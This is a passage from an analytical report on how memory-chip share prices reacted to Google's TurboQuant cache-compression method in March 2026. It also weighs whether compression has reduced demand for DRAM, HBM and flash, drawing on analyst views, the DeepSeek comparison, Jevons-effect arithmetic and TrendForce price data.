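| Samsung Electronics | Memory, including HBM, and consumer electronics | −4.71% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −4.16% |
| Broadcom | Networking and AI chips | −2.95% |
| Qualcomm | Phone chips | +0.15% |

Seagate, another hard disk maker, was down 8.3% at one point during the session, according to Oninvest's *Shares of memory makers in the U.S. and Asia fell*.

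In their note on EDEN, Ben-Basat and colleagues cite slightly different figures from an Investing.com report credited to Reuters. In that report, Samsung fell 4.8%, SK hynix fell 5.9%, and Micron, SanDisk, Western Digital and Seagate fell 3% to 6%. The report is dated 25 March, when it was already Thursday morning in Seoul, so its Korean figures are probably from partway through the trading day. The American range is roughly right for Wednesday, although Micron and SanDisk closed near the bottom of it. Circlo (2026), a less established source, gives falls of 1.6% to 3.5% for Micron, SanDisk and Western Digital, which would put Western Digital below the range.

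On Friday, the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell more than 4% during the day but recovered to close 0.4% lower. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Will Google's TurboQuant compress chip demand or accelerate AI prevalence?* (2026) puts the total fall over Thursday and Friday at 5% for Samsung and 7% for SK hynix, so each lost about 1% or less on Friday. Kim (2026), in *What is Google's 'TurboQuant' that dragged down memory stocks*, describes a continued steep decline that Friday, which fits the prices during the day but not at the close. Lee Kyoung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, attributed the recovery to private investors hunting for bargains as worries about TurboQuant eased.

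### What else moved the market

Micron's shares fell for six consecutive sessions, losing more than 20%, according to a market report on Webull, a trading platform. They fell about 10% across 25 and 26 March, so roughly half the loss came on other days, most of them before Google's post could have affected the price. The slide had puzzled investors because it followed strong earnings, according to Stocktwits' *MU, SNDK, WDC, STX*.

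The war in the Middle East was another cause. The Asia Business Daily's *Diminished Hopes for End of War, TurboQuant Impact*, about Friday's trading, puts the war before TurboQuant in its headline. The Korean won weakened to 1,507 to the dollar on Thursday, which makes Korean shares riskier for foreigners to hold. That day the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.74%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 2.38%. Wallstreetcn's *Following Storage Sell-off, Focus on "Three Major Catalysts"* (2026) also lists doubts about spending by cloud companies as a cause of the fall over March as a whole. AllMind AI's *KOSPI slides further; memory chip stocks battered by Google AI breakthrough* also cites news from the chip designer Arm.

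A smaller key-value cache alone doesn't explain which shares fell most. AMD sells no memory, and its customers would benefit if its chips could serve more users, yet its shares fell further than Micron's. Western Digital makes hard disks, which are far too slow to hold a cache that a model reads for every token, but it fell further than SK hynix, a leading supplier of the HBM that does hold the cache. SanDisk fell furthest, although a running model doesn't normally keep its cache in flash memory, which is what SanDisk makes.

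Still, foreign investors concentrated their selling in memory shares. They sold a net 3.1 trillion won of Kospi shares on Thursday, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Foreigners sell KRW 3 trillion worth of KOSPI shares*, and Samsung and SK hynix accounted for 91% of that. The two are the largest companies in the index, but their size alone would not explain such a high percentage. Korean private investors bought almost exactly as much as the foreigners sold.

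### The sellers' reasoning

The case for selling had three steps:

1. TurboQuant cuts the memory that a running AI model needs to a sixth.
2. AI servers will therefore need less memory.
3. Data centres will therefore buy fewer memory chips.

Global Advisors, a consultancy, describes the fear as a belief that sixfold compression would break the whole growth story for memory chips.

The first step leaves out that Google's figure covers only the cache. Much of the news coverage also left this out, so many investors may never have read about it. Korea JoongAng Daily reported a cut in "memory use". Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley wrote that the algorithm "makes AI inference 8x faster while using 6x less memory", although Google had measured the eightfold gain only on attention scores. *Google's TurboQuant jolts memory stocks, but demand outlook seen intact* (Jo, 2026) described speeds up to eight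 times those of Nvidia's H100, but Google had compared two ways of doing the calculation on the same chip. Schussler wrote that the technique would reduce the cost of training AI, but it compresses the cache of a model that is already trained.

The second step depends on how much of a server's memory holds cache. For Llama-3.3-70B, even a true sixfold reduction in the cache would lower total memory use by only 20% with one full-length conversation, though by 63% with ten. On servers that operators have already bought, a smaller cache leaves room for more users or longer texts. Sales of HBM would fall only if operators bought fewer AI chips or chip designers put less memory beside each one.

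The third step assumes that demand for AI stays about the same and that memory companies were already meeting all the demand for memory. The second assumption was wrong in March 2026, when memory was scarce. Suppose customers want 130 units and factories can make only 100. If better software cuts the need by 20%, customers still want 104 units and the factories sell everything they make. But buyers would compete less for each unit, so prices could fall, and sellers had some reason to worry about profits even in a shortage.

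### What the analysts replied

Almost every analyst in the news reports thought that investors had overreacted, but they gave different reasons.

Some doubted that the technique would be used soon. Yoo Hoi-jun, a professor of AI chip design at KAIST, told Jo that TurboQuant was still an unvalidated research paper and that a smaller cache doesn't necessarily mean less HBM. Kim Rok-ho of Hana Securities said it was unclear how Google's results would carry over to real systems. He also said memory companies might benefit, because unpacking the compressed data could create demand for custom HBM and for memory that does some of the processing itself. Later measurements in vLLM and on AMD's chips confirmed that unpacking adds noticeable processing work, although AMD reduced it with better software rather than new memory.

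According to Global Advisors, the analysis firm FundaAI objected that TurboQuant compresses neither the weights nor the data used in training, which it called the largest users of memory in a data centre. TurboQuant does leave both uncompressed, but they are not always the largest users. In the example with ten full conversations, the cache takes up three quarters of the memory. FundaAI also pointed out that the algorithm had been public for eleven months.

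Others pointed to the memory shortage. Andrew Jackson of Ortus Advisors expected "little difference to demand given the extreme supply constraints". Kim Rok-ho noted that forecasts of memory prices for the second and third quarters had risen. This is a strong argument about 2026, but it has little bearing on what happens once new factories open, and share prices reflect profits over many years.

The most common reply was that cheaper AI would increase the total demand for memory. The trading desk at JPMorgan argued this, as did Kim Dong-won of KB Securities, Lee Sung-hoon of Kiwoom Securities and Youngjin Lee of Samsung Securities. Quartz reported that Ray Wang of the research firm SemiAnalysis had given the broadcaster CNBC a related reason, that more powerful models need better hardware. Lee Jong-wook, also at Samsung Securities, reached the same conclusion but argued that the cost of running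 AI hardly affects demand, which conflicts with his colleague's view that a fall in cost would cause a surge in use. He argued that demand for memory would weaken only if AI services stopped improving or competition between AI companies eased.

A few analysts attributed the fall to causes other than future demand. Ben Barringer of the investment firm Quilter Cheviot told CNBC that shareholders were probably taking profits after a long rise, and called TurboQuant "evolutionary, not revolutionary". Jackson said much the same about Kioxia, whose shares had risen about 700% since the end of August 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *What Do Semiconductors and Paper Have in Common?* quotes an analyst who blamed profit-taking and the war's effect on investors' confidence.

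The analysts' near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of them work for brokerages that earn commissions when clients trade, and Samsung Securities belongs to the same group as Samsung Electronics. When shares fall, reporters who want a second opinion also tend to call people who disagree with the sellers. None of the analysts' published remarks includes a calculation of how much memory a data centre would save.

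By April, opinion had moved further from the original fear. Citi's *A Potential Solution for AI's Memory Crunch?* (2026), a 9 April podcast, presents TurboQuant as a source of new demand for memory, because it could help powerful models run on smartphones, which would then need faster memory. Peter Lee, who heads Citi's analysis of semiconductor and hardware companies, repeated the claim of roughly sixfold compression without loss of accuracy. JPMorgan analysts said March's fall in memory shares reflected a gap between investors' mood and the state of the business, according to Wallstreetcn.

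### The figure of 2.6

The Seoul Economic Daily was more sceptical of Google's figure. The headline of its 27 March report, which Ben-Basat and colleagues cite, puts the "actual effect" at only 2.6 times.

The number is plausible. With the stored lengths included, 3-bit TurboQuant takes 3.125 bits per coordinate, compared with 8 for an FP8 cache, a ratio of 2.56, which rounds to 2.6. Another calculation gives a similar factor of 2.7. For ten full conversations with Llama-3.3-70B, a sixfold smaller cache reduces the server's total memory from 571 GB to 213 GB. The headline alone isn't enough to tell which calculation, if either, was used. Both start from reasonable assumptions and show how Google's factor of six can shrink to less than three, either because the operator already uses a compressed cache or because the weights stay the same size.

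### Who compared TurboQuant with DeepSeek

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, made the best-known comparison when he called TurboQuant "Google's DeepSeek". In a longer version of the remark reported by Kim, he added that AI inference still had room to improve in speed, memory use and power consumption. He was therefore praising the method's efficiency and did not predict lower sales of memory chips.

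Korean newspapers and brokers used the comparison differently, focusing mostly on the market's behaviour in January 2025, when a fall in chip shares turned out to be a good time to buy. Kim Dong-won called Nvidia's recovery after that fall "highly instructive". FundaAI rejected the comparison, arguing that DeepSeek had reduced the computation needed to train and run a model, while TurboQuant affects only the cache.

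### What happened in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the weights and run the model. The company had built R1 on DeepSeek V3, and in December 2024 it reported that the computing for V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but it was far below what investors thought a leading model cost. Many concluded that AI companies might need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

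On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42. The company lost about $593 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss in Wall Street history.

Korea JoongAng Daily wrote that the losses were recovered within a month, and Kim Dong-won said Nvidia's shares even passed their earlier level in that time. Nvidia's closing prices don't quite support either statement. The shares reached $140.11 on 20 February, about 2% below their level of $142.62 before the fall. They then dropped again and closed below $100 in early April, when new American tariffs caused a general sell-off. An investor who bought on 27 January did well in the end, but the shares did not close above $142.62 until June.

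The episode shows that the chip market can grow alongside a large gain in efficiency. The long rise that followed doesn't prove that DeepSeek's efficiency increased demand for chips, because technology companies were also expanding their data centres for other reasons and better models attracted new users.

### How far the comparison holds

In both cases, investors saw a software advance as a threat to hardware sales and sold shares quickly. By then, the DeepSeek V3 report had been public for a month and the TurboQuant paper for eleven months.

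DeepSeek's release was a much larger event for users. It gave them a complete model that they could try the same day and compare directly with the best American models. Google published a blog post and a description of an algorithm, and outside programmers had to write their own versions before anyone could use it. DeepSeek also lowered the cost of building a model, which TurboQuant does not affect.

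DeepSeek V3 had also shrunk the cache by more than TurboQuant can. Its latent attention makes the cache 57 times smaller than it would be with separate keys and values for every head, though the gain over rival models with grouped-query attention was smaller. An investor worried about smaller caches could have found this design in a model that was famous by early 2025, but memory companies went on to have a very good year.

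The losses were also smaller in 2026. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day in 2025, while Micron's fell about 10% over two days in March 2026, when the whole market was falling.

### What a fall in share prices is evidence of

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn and how much risk they are willing to take. A sudden fall after an announcement suggests that some investors now expect lower profits, or think that others will. Economists try to isolate the effect of the news by subtracting the price change they would have expected without it.

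A rough estimate of TurboQuant's effect on Micron's shares on 26 March subtracts the wider market decline from their 7.0% fall. The Nasdaq fell 2.38% that day. If Micron's shares normally move twice as much as the Nasdaq, the general decline accounts for 4.8 points, which leaves 2.2. Subtracting the 4.79% fall in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, also leaves 2.2 points. For SanDisk, the second method leaves 6.2 points. These remainders would understate TurboQuant's effect if it caused some of the index's own fall, and overstate it if investors were also taking profits in memory shares.

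A one-in-five chance that Micron's profits would be permanently halved would be enough to explain even the full two-day fall of 10%, so the fall doesn't imply that investors expected memory sales to collapse.

The timing suggests that attention contributed more to the fall than new information did. Investors who had studied the cache's effect on memory demand could have priced it in when the preprint came out in April 2025. Google's post made larger claims, but the algorithm was the same. Insu Han, a co-author of QJL and PolarQuant, told the Financial Times that the researchers had never imagined an academic question about compressing data would have such a large economic effect, according to Wccftech.

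The people who sold on 25 and 26 March had no test results beyond Google's own, so share prices can't show whether the algorithm preserves accuracy. Whether the sellers were right about demand depends on how much memory customers later bought and at what price, so the partial recovery on Friday doesn't show that they were wrong.

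## Whether compression has reduced demand for memory

Investors who sold memory shares in March 2026 feared that compression would reduce demand for memory chips. Most analysts expected it to increase demand, because cheaper AI would attract more use. By December, memory prices and sales were far above their March levels, but it is hard to tell whether customers would have bought even more memory without compression.

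### The two predictions

InvestorPlace's *What TurboQuant Actually Means for AI Memory Stocks* reports a cautious version of the first prediction from Andrew Rocha, an analyst at Wells Fargo, who said that wide adoption of TurboQuant would quickly raise the question of how much memory the industry needs. Investors had reason to ask, because forecasts of HBM sales relied heavily on caches growing as contexts lengthened from 100,000 tokens to a million or more.

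The market research firm TrendForce made the opposite prediction on 27 March. Its *TurboQuant Reshapes AI Inference* (2026) predicted that lower costs would encourage longer texts and systems of several cooperating agents. It also predicted that demand for HBM would hold up and that demand for ordinary memory and flash would grow strongly. Morgan Stanley estimated that the same hardware could handle contexts four to eight times as long, according to TrendForce's *Decoding Google’s TurboQuant*.

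Peter Lee of Citi cited a precedent from his time in marketing at Samsung, when the memory industry worried that cloud computing would reduce the need for PCs. Computing became cheaper, people used more of it, and memory sales grew.

Kim Joungho, a KAIST professor known as the "father of HBM", also expected demand to hold up, but he thought TurboQuant was too small an advance to matter much. In The Asia Business Daily's *TurboQuant Not Disruptive Enough to Shake Memory Demand*, he called it a continuation of existing compression methods.

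### The Jevons effect

The analysts' main argument relies on what economists call the Jevons effect or Jevons paradox. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power led businesses to run many more engines.

Total demand for memory is the number of uses multiplied by the memory each one needs. If the memory per use falls to a third, total demand rises only if the number of uses more than triples.

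TurboQuant compresses only the cache, so the memory per use shrinks by less than the cache does. Ten full-length conversations with Llama-3.3-70B need 571 GB in BF16, of which 430 GB is cache. A threefold smaller cache takes 143 GB and brings the total down to 284 GB, about half. How much use must grow to bring the total back to 571 GB depends on how the operator adds conversations:

- If the new conversations share the existing copy of the weights, the same memory holds 30 of them, so use must triple.
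- If every ten conversations need their own copy of the weights, the same memory holds 20, so use must double.

If each copy of the weights serves only one full conversation, compression cuts total memory from 184 GB to 155 GB, and growth of 18% is enough to offset the saving.

Customers respond to price, which falls by less than the memory requirement. Suppose memory makes up 75% of a server's cost and the operator passes on the whole saving. Halving the memory then lowers the price by 37.5%. Use must double to keep memory demand from falling, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 1.5, meaning use grows by roughly 1.5% for each 1% fall in price. With an elasticity of 1, spending would stay constant but memory demand would fall.

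Growth in use is a Jevons effect only if lower costs caused it. According to Nvidia data in TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026), the average answer has grown more than fivefold a year since late 2024, to between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens. At that rate, answers triple in length in about eight months, which would cancel a threefold reduction in the memory needed to cache them. But models write longer answers mainly because longer reasoning improves results, and the trend began before TurboQuant.

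### Which memory a smaller cache affects

AI servers use three main kinds of memory:

- HBM holds the model's weights and the caches of active conversations. Google's TPU 8i, a chip for running models, has 288 GB of it and can read 8,601 GB per second.
- Ordinary DRAM serves the main processor. It holds programs and data, including the tools that AI agents call, and can also hold the caches of inactive conversations.
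- Flash is slower and cheaper, and keeps its data without power. Servers use it in solid-state drives (SSDs) for model files, documents and, increasingly, inactive caches.

A smaller cache can reduce the need for all three kinds of memory, but only the portion that holds the cache. Agents, for example, need more ordinary DRAM for reasons unrelated to the cache. TrendForce expects systems for agents to move from one main processor for every four or eight AI chips to about one per chip.

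Caches can take up a lot of flash. Nvidia's CMX storage system, introduced in January 2026, manages about 9,600 TB per rack, enough for some 220,000 full-length Llama-3.3-70B caches in BF16, or 760,000 with 4-bit TurboQuant. An operator could respond to compression by buying fewer racks or keeping old conversations for longer. A compressed cache also takes less time to copy back, which makes it more worthwhile to keep.

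AI chips also have a small amount of very fast on-chip memory, which could in principle replace some HBM. Hart (2026), in *Google's TPUs and Software Tackle 75% AI Memory Costs*, writes that the TPU 8i's 384 MiB is enough to hold caches entirely on-chip. But for Llama-3.3-70B, that memory would hold the cache for only about 1,200 tokens in BF16, or 4,000 with 4-bit TurboQuant, so longer conversations would still need HBM.

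### Prices and sales since March

Some sellers of PC memory modules panicked and cut their prices after Google's announcement, according to Mujtaba in *Everyone Thought Google's TurboQuant Would Solve The Memory Crisis*. The effect disappeared within days.

Contract prices, which manufacturers negotiate with large customers, kept rising. On 31 March 2026, TrendForce forecast in *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* that second-quarter contract prices would rise 58–63% for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM, and 70–75% for flash.

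The table's figures come from TrendForce. The earliest are from its report *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), and the later ones are from three articles by the trade news site Evertiq: *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Revenue is in billions of dollars and includes HBM. The price changes after the first quarter are forecasts or estimates.

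| Quarter of 2026 | Conventional DRAM contract prices | Industry revenue | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +93–98% | 97.0 | 37.3 | 28.0 | 21.8 |
| Second | +58–63% | 154.7 | 61.0 | 38.6 | 36.0 |
| Third | +13–18% | 192.6 | 72.8 | 55.3 | 39.8 |
| Fourth | +10–15% | | | | |

Revenue doubled between the first and third quarters, mostly because of higher prices. If the price estimates are right, conventional DRAM cost about 1.8 to 1.9 times as much in the third quarter as in the first. Shipments measured in bits grew only modestly in the second quarter, when suppliers' stocks were at historic lows.

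The shortage became highly profitable for Micron. Its revenue had already quadrupled in the results it published in June (Wheatley, 2026, *Soaring memory chip demand helps Micron quadruple its revenue and crush expectations*). In the quarter it reported on 30 September, revenue was $54.2 billion, 379% more than a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Micron Q4 2026 Earnings*). The gross margin was 87%, meaning production costs took 13 cents of each dollar of sales. Micron forecast revenue of $61.5 billion for the next quarter.

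All three manufacturers expected strong demand. Micron predicted that the industry would ship more than twice as many bits of DRAM and flash to data centres in 2026 as in 2024. Samsung expected a shortage in the second half of 2026 even if some demand from PCs and phones weakened. Both forecasts appear in XenoSpectrum's *退役サーバーからDDR4を回収 Googleがメモリ供給防衛へ踏み込む* (2026), a Japanese report on Google's memory supply. SK hynix, which would profit from a larger market, made the Jevons argument. Its chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, argued that memory-saving technology lets each unit of memory handle more context, which makes AI services more economical and so expands the market.

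Memory price rises slowed sharply after the first quarter, just after Google's announcement, but TrendForce doesn't attribute the slowdown to compression. It points to long-term agreements, which now cap prices on nearly half the volume customers buy, and to PC and phone makers, which can't absorb much higher costs. Suppliers are also adding capacity.

HBM, the memory that cache compression affects most directly, became cheaper early in 2026, but TurboQuant can't have caused that decline. According to TrendForce, falling HBM contract prices were already holding back SK hynix's average prices in the first quarter, which ended a week after Google's post. HBM prices later rose again. Evertiq reports that TrendForce estimated an increase of 8–13% in the third quarter and forecast 15–20% for the fourth.

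High prices also reflect decisions by suppliers. Li (2026) reports in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* that suppliers signalled in July that they would raise prices by around 30% in the third quarter, about twice TrendForce's forecast. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that manufacturers were restricting shipments in October, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. But TrendForce expected total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both forecasts could be right if the cuts fall on customers without long-term agreements.

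### Google's own memory shortage

Google was still short of memory five months after it promoted TurboQuant as a way to save memory. At SEMICON Taiwan on 1 September, Nikhil Cherian of Google Cloud said that high-performance memory made up more than 75% of an AI server's hardware cost.

Memory's share of a server's cost depends on prices as well as on how much memory the server contains. If memory prices double and nothing else changes, a 60% share rises to 75%. The figure therefore doesn't show that Google's servers need more memory than before.

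Google has also begun taking DDR4, an older type of DRAM, out of retired servers and connecting it to new AI servers through a special interface. It hasn't disclosed how much memory it reuses or what the new servers use it for. Google says the recovered memory can't meet its needs alone, and XenoSpectrum cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that the company had also asked memory manufacturers to increase production.

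DDR4 is far too slow to replace HBM. Meta, which has published details of a similar system, lists a nominal peak of 76 GB per second for its reused DDR4 and 614 GB per second for its new DDR5. The figure for the HBM on Google's TPU 8i is 8,601 GB per second. Meta keeps frequently used data in DDR5 and the rest in DDR4. For one type of machine learning server, this cut the number Meta needed by 25%.

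Google has taken apart old servers to reuse their slow memory, which is good evidence that TurboQuant had not removed the company's need for more memory by September. This is weaker evidence of how much memory the algorithm can save, because Google hasn't disclosed how widely it uses TurboQuant.

Other cloud companies face similar pressure. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put DRAM and flash at 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and forecast 68% for 2027, when total capital spending would be 50% higher. On those figures, memory spending would more than double and all other capital spending would fall by about 9%.

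### Flash as an extension of memory

Companies are also looking for cheaper places to store data that would otherwise take up HBM or DRAM. In December 2026, Kioxia and Nvidia demonstrated a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 144 SSDs (Amir, 2026, *Kioxia says enterprise SSDs can serve as a viable alternative to HBM*). The SSDs had 1.1 petabytes of flash, about 80 times the capacity of the rack's HBM.

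Flash can add capacity, but it is slower than HBM. Suppose each chip has two SSDs that each read 14 GB per second. Loading a full-length Llama-3.3-70B cache would take about 1.5 seconds in BF16 and 0.45 seconds with 4-bit TurboQuant. A user returning to an old conversation would hardly notice either delay. But if the chip had to read the whole cache from flash for every token, the model could generate only about two tokens per second, even with compression.

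Flash can therefore replace HBM mainly for inactive caches. Moving these caches to flash can reduce demand for HBM and DRAM while increasing demand for flash. TrendForce expects data centres and other businesses to need over 80% more SSD capacity in 2026 than in 2025, as cloud companies expand their systems for running AI models.

### Why these figures can't isolate TurboQuant's effect

Any effect of TurboQuant in 2026 was probably too small to see in market data. It became an option in vLLM only in spring, and many operators had good reasons to stay with FP8. If servers with 5% of the world's memory had used TurboQuant and halved their memory needs, total demand would have fallen by 2.5%. By comparison, DRAM revenue rose by 24.5% in the third quarter alone.

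TurboQuant's effect on demand for memory can't be measured directly, because many other things changed at the same time and nobody can observe 2026 without it. Cloud companies built more data centres, AI agents became more common, answers grew longer, and manufacturers shifted production from consumer products to servers.

The shortage also makes sales a poor measure of demand, because a small fall in demand shortens the queue of buyers without reducing shipments. High prices give operators a reason to compress their caches, so prices and the use of compression could rise together even if compression reduces demand.

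The data contradict the prediction of an immediate collapse. They are consistent with a Jevons effect, but also with a small reduction in demand hidden by much larger growth from other causes.

### The case for lower demand later

Compression could still reduce demand once more servers use it and the shortage ends. In April, Lee expected the technology to appear in products in late 2026, spread gradually in 2027 and bring meaningful changes in 2028. On that timetable, the 2026 figures are weak evidence of its eventual effect on demand.

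Contracts could further delay any fall in memory sales. Buyers were signing multi-year agreements at many times the previous year's prices, according to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 31 KV Cache Meets Memory Wall* (2026). A buyer committed to a fixed quantity can't order less as soon as its software improves, so savings might not reduce sales until the contract ends.

By then, supply may have caught up. TrendForce forecast at a November event that quarterly rises in conventional DRAM prices would slow to between 0% and 5% in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). In March, it had expected little new flash capacity before late 2027 or 2028. Once factories can meet all the demand, manufacturers will lose sales if customers need less memory.

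The Jevons effect may also weaken as the most valuable uses of AI become common. Evidence from November 2026 points in different directions:

- Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that companies tracked by the payments firm Ramp increased their token use 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold. Use therefore grew much faster than the cost per token fell.
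- Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, finds that use and prices are changing at about the same speed. Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years ago, but prices have fallen almost as fast.
- Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Spending there has stopped growing, and Kedrosky puts the price elasticity close to zero.

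Kedrosky's two findings are hard to reconcile. If spending is flat while prices fall, use must be growing as fast as prices fall, which means an elasticity of about 1. With an elasticity near zero, spending would fall along with prices. Even an elasticity of 1 is below the 1.5 needed in the example above. None of the three comparisons separates the effect of lower prices from the effect of better models, so the true elasticity could be lower than the growth in use suggests.

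The case that compression reduces demand for memory is stronger for smaller caches in general than for TurboQuant alone. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash needs about 0.4 GB of cache for a text that takes 43 GB in Llama-3.3-70B. This hundredfold difference comes from the model's design. If most companies adopted such designs, use would have to grow enormously to fill the same amount of memory with cache. Google's 330-fold increase in tokens shows that growth on that scale is possible for a while, but it can't continue indefinitely.

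High memory prices encourage compression. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At those prices, the 304 GB that 4-bit TurboQuant saves on ten full Llama-3.3-70B conversations would be worth about $7,300 to $13,400.

Chip designers could eventually use such savings to buy less memory. Nvidia has already halved the ordinary DRAM planned for its Vera Rubin systems, although TrendForce attributes this to a shortage, not lower demand. If the systems work well with less memory, Nvidia may keep the smaller capacity after the shortage ends. A fall in the amount of HBM per AI chip while manufacturers had plenty to sell would be better evidence that compression reduces demand.
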